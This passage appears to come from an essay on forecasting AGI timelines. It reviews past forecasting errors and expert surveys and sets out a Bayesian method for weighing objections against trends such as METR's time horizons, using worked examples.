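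Cautious forecasts from people who expected fast progress were also too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. In her post for Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours. In November, METR measured it at about a working week, or 40 hours. That is at the top of her January range and well below her revised guess, so she may have overcorrected after being surprised, although METR had changed its tasks and the year was not over.

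The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a similar error with the 80% horizon. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an unusually good record) expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was still about 10% short of the forecasts, but with more than seven months left and horizons still doubling every few months, the forecasts were almost certainly too low.

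### What optimists predicted

Optimists have made more famous mistakes. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Karnofsky cites a historical review that found that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that few experts afterwards spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial software for narrow tasks. The record therefore contains one clear period of failed AGI forecasts rather than a new one every decade, so it is weaker evidence against present forecasts than sceptics often suggest.

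Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now" because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus opens his essay with this prediction and points out that AI had not replaced any radiologists by 2022. Hinton later said that he had meant only image reading, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Reading scans is one part of a radiologist's job, so even a correct forecast about images would not have supported his advice.

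Self-driving cars followed a similar course. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he said that a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Neither happened. Waymo, a sister company of Google, now runs driverless taxis in several American cities, so the technology did arrive, but years later and in fewer places than forecast.

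More recent claims from AI companies have also missed their dates. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection, scores several as false:

- In 2024, Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single person the next year. In 2025 he moved the date for superintelligence to that year or "next year for sure".
- In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. He did not say whose code, or whether lines that a person later rewrote would count.

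AI 2027's authors, the AI Futures Project, have published their revisions unusually openly. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within a few years. These are some of the dates by which an author gave the milestone a 50% chance:

| When | Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| While writing the scenario | Daniel Kokotajlo | AGI | 2027 |
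| 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 |
| End of 2025 | Eli Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | March 2032 |
| August 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Lifland's date, which comes from a model with each input set to his median, moved by about five years in less than a year. Lifland and colleagues had a good reason for the last change, because METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress twice as fast as before. They also make the new date conditional on companies not deliberately slowing down. But such large revisions suggest that the latest date could move just as far again. The forecast depends heavily on how much AI speeds up programmers, which is hard to measure. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median estimate of this speedup in the middle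 of the year was a factor of 2. He thought it could be as low as 1.04, while Anthropic's staff had put their own figure at about 4.

### How selection shapes the record

Two recent scorecards seem to contradict each other. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five well-known predictions whose dates have passed and finds that only one came true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of results and finds that superforecasters and the public expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Only company leaders were too optimistic, and not by much. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months.

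Selection explains most of the difference. The ledger collects the most prominent public predictions, which usually become prominent by being extreme. *2025 in AI predictions* acknowledges that it has the same problem. It scored one of the 12 predictions it checked as right and another as partly right, but a prediction that 2025 would be an ordinary year would not have been notable. One of the ten failed predictions was too pessimistic about AI.

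Deadlines distort the record in another way. One of the failed predictions gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, in 2025. A common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. This forecast scored 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for a coin toss. A sceptic who gave a 1% chance would have scored 0.0001. But OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem nine months after the deadline. If the sceptic had expected AI to need until 2050, the optimist was much closer to the truth. A fair comparison needs forecasts for several dates, so that being slightly early costs less than being decades late.

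Vague wording causes trouble on both sides. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that "we may see" the first AI agents join the workforce that year. The ledger counts this as a miss, though "may" allows for almost any result. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes nine predictions for the next year, and the last is simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that nobody will be able to score this prediction because it has no definition. The *State of AI Report* had graded its previous ten predictions strictly, counting two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

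The best evidence comes from studies that asked everyone the same precise questions in advance. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach Olympiad gold by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. Forecasters did better on other measures of AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. Half of the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030, so even a group that leaned towards early dates did not greatly overestimate progress over the next twelve months. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two *AI 2027* authors overestimated progress on a test of research engineering, while progress on a hacking test was faster than the typical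 forecast.

Cotra also made ten forecasts about specific tasks for 2026, giving five an 80% chance and the other five 20%. Those probabilities imply that AI will do about 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5 of the tasks by the end of the year. She scored the forecasts on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had completed a Pokémon game and solved the hardest Olympiad problem, and had probably made a passable visual novel. It had found proofs good enough for a top mathematics journal, but perhaps could not yet write the paper. It was nowhere near organizing a wedding for 100 guests, which Cotra attributes to poor reliability and judgement. She thinks the milestones came 30–50% faster than she had expected. She also points out that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which are the easiest for AI.

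Forecasts about AI's performance on tests and mathematics have mostly been too slow since 2022, while famous forecasts about jobs and machines in the physical world have mostly been too fast. The second pattern may be exaggerated because it relies on famous forecasts, and there is at least one clear exception to both patterns. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were slightly too high on benchmarks and much too low on AI companies' revenue. A sceptic can still fairly cite the record against a claim that AI will replace most office workers within a year, but it is much weaker support for the claim that models will soon stop improving.

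### What surveys and forecasters expect now

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academic researchers. Asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, 76% said it was unlikely or very unlikely. The question didn't mention a date, so the result doesn't show that experts think AGI is far away, though people often cite it that way. Like LeCun's remark about scaling, the majority's answer is compatible with AGI in 2028. The answers also depend on what respondents counted as a "current approach". Someone thinking only of larger pretrained models could accept all the progress since then without changing their mind, because much of it came from training models to reason.

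The wording of a survey question can move the forecast date for AGI by decades. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. Researchers who give such different answers to nearly the same question probably don't have a settled view that a survey could measure.

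Metaculus's best-known AGI question requires a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a complicated model car. In 2020, its forecasters typically expected such a system to take about 50 years, but by early 2025 they expected it to take about five.

| Forecasters | When they answered | What they forecast | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
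| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | All tasks | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | All occupations | 2116 |
| Metaculus | Early 2025 | Turing test, exams and model car | About 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work, at limited cost | 2050 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The forecasts in the last two rows were made only six months apart, but their dates differ by 23 years. Some of the gap comes from different definitions, since AI could automate AI research before it could do every other office job. Some comes from who answered, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on forecasting it. The institute's panel also answered before METR published the estimate for Anthropic that led Lifland and colleagues to move their dates.

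The panel's record gives some reason to think that 2050 is too late, since it underestimated how fast time horizons would grow within a single year. But a forecaster who misjudges a benchmark can still be right about AGI if the benchmark measures the part of the work that is easiest for AI. Economists are even more cautious about the consequences. In another of the institute's surveys, they expected the American economy to be growing by only about 3.5% a year by 2050, even if AI could outperform the best people at research and programming by 2030. They were asked to assume that AI would progress rapidly, so their answer is not a forecast of late AGI.

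## How to combine an objection with a trend

A forecaster who finds a trend convincing but thinks an objection to it has some force can treat the objection as a claim that something will stop the trend short of AGI, give that claim a probability, and decide in advance which results would change that probability. This is better than picking a side or settling on a number somewhere in between, as many people do. The arithmetic is easy, and most mistakes come from the numbers people put into it.

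The probabilities in the worked examples below are invented to illustrate the method. They all concern AGI by the end of 2032, under a definition based on work.

### State the barrier

The first step is to restate the objection as a claim that a barrier exists, meaning something that makes AGI by the date very unlikely. Take the complaint that language models learn too slowly from experience. Written out in full, with a probability for each line if the lines above it are true, it might look like this:

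- Models need far more examples than people do to learn something new (95%).
- A system with that weakness cannot do a large part of office work as well as a skilled person (60%).
- Developers will neither remove the weakness nor find a way round it before the end of 2032 (50%).

The second line is the bridge premise. The barrier exists only if all three lines are true, so its probability is 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.50, or about 0.3. Someone can therefore be almost certain that models learn slowly and still give the barrier only about a 30% chance.

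Trend arguments also need their premises stated. In the debate with Demski, Tsvi complained that people with short AGI timelines go straight from "AI can now do many new tasks" to "current research will soon produce AI that succeeds at truly novel ones". Tsvi suggested two premises that might fill the gap. One is that the tasks AI can do have been getting steadily more novel and will continue to. The other is that AI doesn't need to be creative itself, as long as it helps human researchers build creative AI within a few years. Different evidence bears on each premise, so forecasters have to say which one they rely on.

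### Mix the two forecasts

The next step is to make one forecast on the assumption that the barrier exists and another on the assumption that it doesn't, and weight each by its probability:

P(AGI) = P(AGI | barrier) × P(barrier) + P(AGI | no barrier) × P(no barrier)

Suppose the chance of AGI by the date is 5% with the barrier and 50% without it. Then

P(AGI) = 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.70 = 36.5%

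The 5% allows for AGI by a route the objection overlooks, such as a system that isn't built on a language model. The other figure is only 50% because the trend could still slow for an unrelated reason, or continue without leading to AGI.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to claims that physics experiments could not destroy the world. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

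Arguments about AGI are unreliable enough that both sides should correct their forecasts substantially for the chance that their argument is wrong. A sceptic who is 80% sure of an argument that AGI by 2032 is impossible, and who would put the chance at 40% if that argument were wrong, should forecast 8% rather than zero. A trend forecaster who is 75% sure of an argument that implies 95%, and who would say 20% if it were wrong, should forecast 76%.

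Under this formula, completely refuting an objection raises the forecast only to the no-barrier forecast, which in the main example means from 36.5% to 50%. To justify 90%, a forecaster needs positive reasons to think that the trend leads to AGI. In this example, the no-barrier forecast also affects the result more than the chance of the barrier does. Lowering the no-barrier forecast by ten percentage points lowers the overall forecast by seven points, while raising the chance of the barrier by ten points lowers it by 4.5.

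### Update on a test

The third step is to choose a test that a system would be much more likely to pass if there were no barrier. For slow learning, an AI could start work at a company it has never seen and receive the same instructions and corrections as a new employee. It passes if it makes no more mistakes than the employee after a month, without extra training from its developer. Suppose the chance that some AI passes by the end of 2027 is 10% with the barrier and 60% without it. If one passes, Bayes' rule gives

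P(barrier | pass) = (0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 6.7%

| | Before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the barrier | 30% | 7% | 49% |
| Chance of AGI by the date | 36.5% | 47% | 28% |

The overall chance of a pass is 45%. If we weight the two possible later forecasts by their chances, 45% and 55%, they average to 36.5%, the same as the forecast before the test. This is true of every test, so someone who would raise their forecast after a pass must lower it after a failure, though perhaps only slightly if a failure was likely.

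The calculation assumes that the test result is evidence only about the barrier. A pass might also be evidence that AI in general is improving faster than expected, in which case the 50% should rise too.

### Inside and outside views

Forecasters often call a trend the "outside view" and an objection the "inside view". The outside view originally meant ignoring the details of a case and looking at statistics for similar cases. For example, a team could estimate how long it will take to write a new school curriculum by finding out how long other teams took. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complains that people now use the term for many other things, including extending a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that resembles science fiction. He guesses that only a fifth of uses involve a class of past cases. The other uses gain credibility from the original method's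 good reputation without applying that method.

People who take an outside view can also disagree about which evidence to use. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* offered several outside views that pointed to a later date for AGI, including one based on interest rates, which economists would expect to rise if investors thought AGI was near. A commenter objected that the post dismissed METR's chart for having too few data points but relied on a single interest rate with many causes. The critic replied that neither was reliable.

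Kokotajlo also criticizes averaging inside-view and outside-view forecasts with weights chosen by intuition. An equal average of 5% and 50% is 27.5%. The mixture gives the same answer only for someone who thinks the barrier has a 50% chance of existing, and a person who simply averaged may never have considered that chance. The starting weight in the mixture is still a judgement, but it is the probability of a definite claim, so people can argue about it and a test can change it.

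Several readers defended the distinction. One found it useful to distinguish reasoning based on patterns from reasoning about mechanisms, and most objections to near-term AGI concern mechanisms. Explanations of what drives a trend usually leave something out, especially methods that nobody has invented yet, so they can make limits look closer than they are. But patterns also break. Someone who extrapolated Spain's long run of economic growth in 2008 would have been badly wrong about the next five years, and someone who had looked at its building boom might have done better.

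### Limits that the trend already includes

Language models have never been able to learn on the job, yet METR's time horizon has grown exponentially since 2019. The measured growth rate therefore already includes the effect of this weakness. Suppose horizons would have doubled every three months without the weakness, but doubled every four months with it. METR's chart would show a doubling time of four months. A forecaster who then lengthens it to five months "because models can't learn on the job" has counted the weakness twice.

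An old weakness justifies a lower forecast only if it will hold AI back more in the future than it has so far. This could happen because the tasks change. Someone can finish a one-day task without knowing much about the employer, but a six-month project may depend on what they learn along the way. A resource could also run out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, cites an estimate that language models will run out of good public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Earlier models didn't face that shortage, so past progress can't already reflect it.

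A weakness that hasn't mattered yet may still matter later. Computer chips gave off heat during the three decades when their clock speeds rose, and then heat stopped the rise. The mixture should therefore use the probability that the weakness will start to limit progress before the date, which may be much lower than the probability that it exists.

Trend forecasters can make the same mistake in reverse. Some of them expected METR's line to steepen because AI was helping programmers, and the 2025 critic asked whether the line already included that help. It did include the help programmers were getting at the time, so only an increase in AI's contribution can make progress faster than the line implies. METR's later study of Anthropic found evidence of such an increase, so the forecasters were probably right that the line would steepen, although the critic's logic was correct.

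### Which premise to blame

When an objection leads to a false prediction, a critic can keep the objection's main claim by giving up the bridge premise. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment always tests a group of hypotheses together and, when the result contradicts them, "does not designate which one should be changed".

Giving up the other premise is sometimes right. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) describes the case of Uranus, which was discovered in 1781 and did not move as Newton's theory predicted. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew of every planet. They calculated where another planet would have to be, and astronomers found Neptune with a telescope. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet he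 called Vulcan. But Vulcan does not exist, and this time Newton's theory was wrong and was replaced by Einstein's.

Both rescues were reasonable to propose, but only the Neptune one had independent evidence. OpenAI's explanation for its model's low score on ARC-AGI-3 was more like the Neptune one, because the score tripled when the company changed the setup it had blamed.

Gershman also gives a formula for dividing the blame. Let h be the main claim, such as "models do not understand mathematics", and let a be the bridge premise that a system without understanding cannot produce a certain proof. Then the proof appears. If h and a together ruled it out, and it was certain to appear otherwise, the new probability of the main claim is

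P(h | proof) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

For a critic who was 90% sure of the main claim, the result depends on how firmly they had held the bridge premise:

| Confidence in the bridge premise before the proof | Confidence in the main claim after it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 82% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 95% | 31% |

Before a test of whether models can produce proofs, critics who doubt that models understand should write down the bridge premise, that proofs require understanding, and how confident they are in it. Otherwise, they may later misremember having been unsure all along. If a model passes, a critic who was never sure of the premise can keep most of their belief that models lack understanding, but the more confident they were in the premise, the more they have to give up that belief.

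Which premise was false matters less for a forecast, because either way the two together no longer give a reason to expect failure at that task. The critic can propose a new bridge premise, but that premise needs its own probability.

The sigmoid forecasts of AI progress raise the same problem. Ge and colleagues compared METR's exponential with their model of base and reasoning ability, and found that the two gave similar projections until about July 2026. After that, METR's curve kept rising ever faster while theirs levelled off, so the autumn was a fair time to test them. METR's November results showed no plateau. But Ge and colleagues said that their predicted plateau depended on no new breakthrough as large as reasoning. The results are therefore strong evidence against the plateau, but weaker evidence against the theory that progress comes from a series of sigmoids. A trend forecaster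 whose predicted date passes without AGI could similarly blame the choice of tasks or a shortage of chips.

### Several arguments, one assumption

Critics often present several objections, and it is natural to think that each one lowers the forecast further. Suppose there are three, each with a 30% chance of being a barrier. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is real is

1 − 0.7³ = 66%

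and the forecast falls to 20%. But if all three depend on the same assumption, they may stand or fall together. The chance of a barrier is then still 30% and the forecast is still 36.5%.

There is a lot of overlap between the objections about learning on the job, efficient generalization and the amount of data that models need. All three would lose much of their force if developers found a way for models to learn reliably from a few examples, so a forecaster who counts them separately will be too pessimistic.

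Forecasts that agree with each other can mislead in the same way. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, review more than 50 years of research and report that combining forecasts usually improves accuracy. A simple average is also surprisingly hard to beat with more elaborate weights. In the classic case, Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was remarkably close to the truth. Averaging works because some of the errors cancel out, which they can't do if everybody makes the same error. If n forecasts each have an error variance of σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance of the average's error is

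σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ten independent forecasts, the typical error falls by 68%. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls by only 9%.

Many forecasts of early AGI use METR's time horizons. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. Five forecasts from the same chart may therefore provide little more evidence than one. A forecaster would probably learn more by combining one of them with a forecast based on something else, such as economic data, if both are reasonably good.

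### When a pass proves little

The pass in the main example raised the forecast a lot because a system with the barrier had only a 10% chance of passing. Suppose developers trained the system specifically for the test and raised that chance to 50%. A pass would then leave the probability of the barrier at 26% and raise the forecast to 38% instead of 47%.

This is a real risk with public benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 was given questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam, with one answer option missing. It guessed the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that the exam was in its training data. In another case, Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 for conversation and entered it in a public ranking, but that version differed considerably from the one it released.

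A legitimate pass can also be weak evidence if the test doesn't require the ability that AI supposedly lacks. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Ajeya Cotra observes that a hundred-question school math test is really a hundred 30-second tasks. Many software projects that would take one person months may likewise be collections of shorter tasks. If so, AI agents that can reliably do two weeks of work might complete much longer projects by dividing them up, with some agents managing others. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

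A time horizon of several months would therefore be poor evidence that AI could learn on the job. But it would weaken the bridge premise, because it would mean AI could do long projects without that ability.

### The steps applied to three objections

**"Language models are stochastic parrots."** As Bender now uses the phrase, it is a description and comes with no bridge premise. Suppose someone is 90% sure that it is true. Since it makes no difference to what AI will be able to do, the chance of AGI is 50% whether it is true or not:

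0.90 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 50%

Every test has a likelihood ratio of 1, so no result can change the person's mind about the description, and changing their mind wouldn't affect the forecast. Anyone who thinks the phrase should lower the forecast is assuming a premise that links the two, and should write that premise down.

**"Models only recombine known solutions, so they cannot solve a famous problem that has defeated the experts."** This version does imply a prediction. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a sceptic thought the objection had a 60% chance of being true. The sceptic gave AI a 1% chance of contributing heavily to such a solution that year if the objection was true and a 10% chance if it was false, and gave AGI a 23% chance overall. After the Riemann proof, the chance that the objection is true falls to 13% and the AGI forecast rises to 44%.

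The solutions to the Navier–Stokes and Hirsch problems add less evidence than they seem to, because the same improvements in AI probably produced all three results. If the sceptic treated the results as independent and applied the factor of ten three times, the objection's probability would fall to 0.15%, which is far too low. A sceptic might now say that AI will fail where no program can check the answer. That objection is reasonable but new, so its probability has to come from evidence about that kind of work.

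**"Models learn too slowly from experience."** This is the objection from the main example, and the evidence so far is mixed. In the debate with Tsvi, Demski said he no longer considered models' need for data fundamental after reading about the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person encounters. By adjusting the design and repeating the data, the researchers got their models to the level of GPT-2. But GPT-2 was a weak model, so this result is not very surprising even if there is a barrier. If the result had a 60% chance of occurring with the barrier and an 80% chance without it, the probability of the barrier falls from 30% to 24%.

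Epoch AI's experiment, by contrast, is evidence for the barrier, because two models with limited budgets fell far short of a training method that people had invented. If that failure was 95% likely with the barrier and 80% likely without it, the chance of the barrier goes back up to 28%, and the forecast for AGI ends at 38%, almost where it started. The trial at an unfamiliar company could move the forecast by about ten points in either direction, far more than either of these results did.

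### The case against explicit numbers

Some critics think that calculations like these do more harm than good. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Nobody has a record of past AGIs or an accepted theory of how AI progresses, so most of the inputs are guesses, and the arithmetic can make those guesses look more reliable than they are.

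Forecasters' own accounts support this complaint. Demski admitted that his estimates depended heavily on whom he had talked to last. His median date for superintelligence was decades away after he talked to Tsvi, but only years away after he talked to Kokotajlo. Sarma and colleagues also cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

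One answer is to use ranges. If the chance of the barrier is 10% to 60%, the chance of AGI with it is 1% to 15%, and the chance without it is 30% to 70%, then the forecast is 13% to 65%. That range is wide, but it can still settle some decisions. A precaution worth taking at a 2% chance of AGI is worth taking anywhere in the range, and a plan that makes sense only above 80% doesn't make sense anywhere in it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) also recommends that analysts express uncertainty in other ways besides a single probability.

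Sarma and colleagues propose that governments treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. Military planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also note that a 20% chance of some event doesn't help an official who needs to know whether a policy would change it. This is good advice for planning, but governments still need rough probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments don't prepare for an alien invasion. Presumably this is because governments think one is very unlikely.

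Writing numbers down also exposes mistakes that are easy to miss in words. Someone who says that models "fundamentally" lack an ability may not have noticed that their forecast also depends on developers taking ten years to supply it. People can still choose inputs that give the answer they want, but choosing the inputs before working out the result helps prevent this.

### Observations that should change a forecast

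The most useful observations are those to which sceptics and trend forecasters would give very different probabilities beforehand. A sceptic should expect AGI sooner if:

- An AI learns an unfamiliar job from the corrections a new employee would get, and after a month does it as well as the employee.
- The tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside AI companies grow from the ten minutes or so that Naam estimated to a full working day.
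- Models match people on a new kind of private test as soon as it appears, before developers have had time to train for it.
- Experts who don't know the source judge research questions chosen by AI to be as worthwhile as those chosen by good researchers.

A trend forecaster should expect AGI later if:

- The longest time horizon fails to double in a year, although several companies have released new models and the testers have enough long tasks to measure them. At 105 days per doubling it should grow elevenfold in that time, and even at seven months per doubling it should more than triple.
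- Horizons on benchmarks keep doubling, but the 80% horizon on companies' own work is still under an hour at the end of 2027.
- AI does most of the research at the leading companies, but models improve no faster than they did in 2025.
- New models keep getting better at predicting text but stop improving on tasks unlike their training data.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI automates more than half of AI research, anyone who expects AGI to arrive late should reconsider. They also warn that companies may need more automation just to keep progress at its present rate. The share of research that AI does is therefore less informative than how fast models improve as that share grows.

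Some people expect the best evidence on unfamiliar tasks to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Kaplan's figures suggest that developers can make large gains with much smaller runs, so forecasters needn't wait for one that size. If companies deliberately slow down, a flat line on METR's chart will be a reason to expect AGI later, but it won't be evidence that any of the barriers sceptics propose exists.
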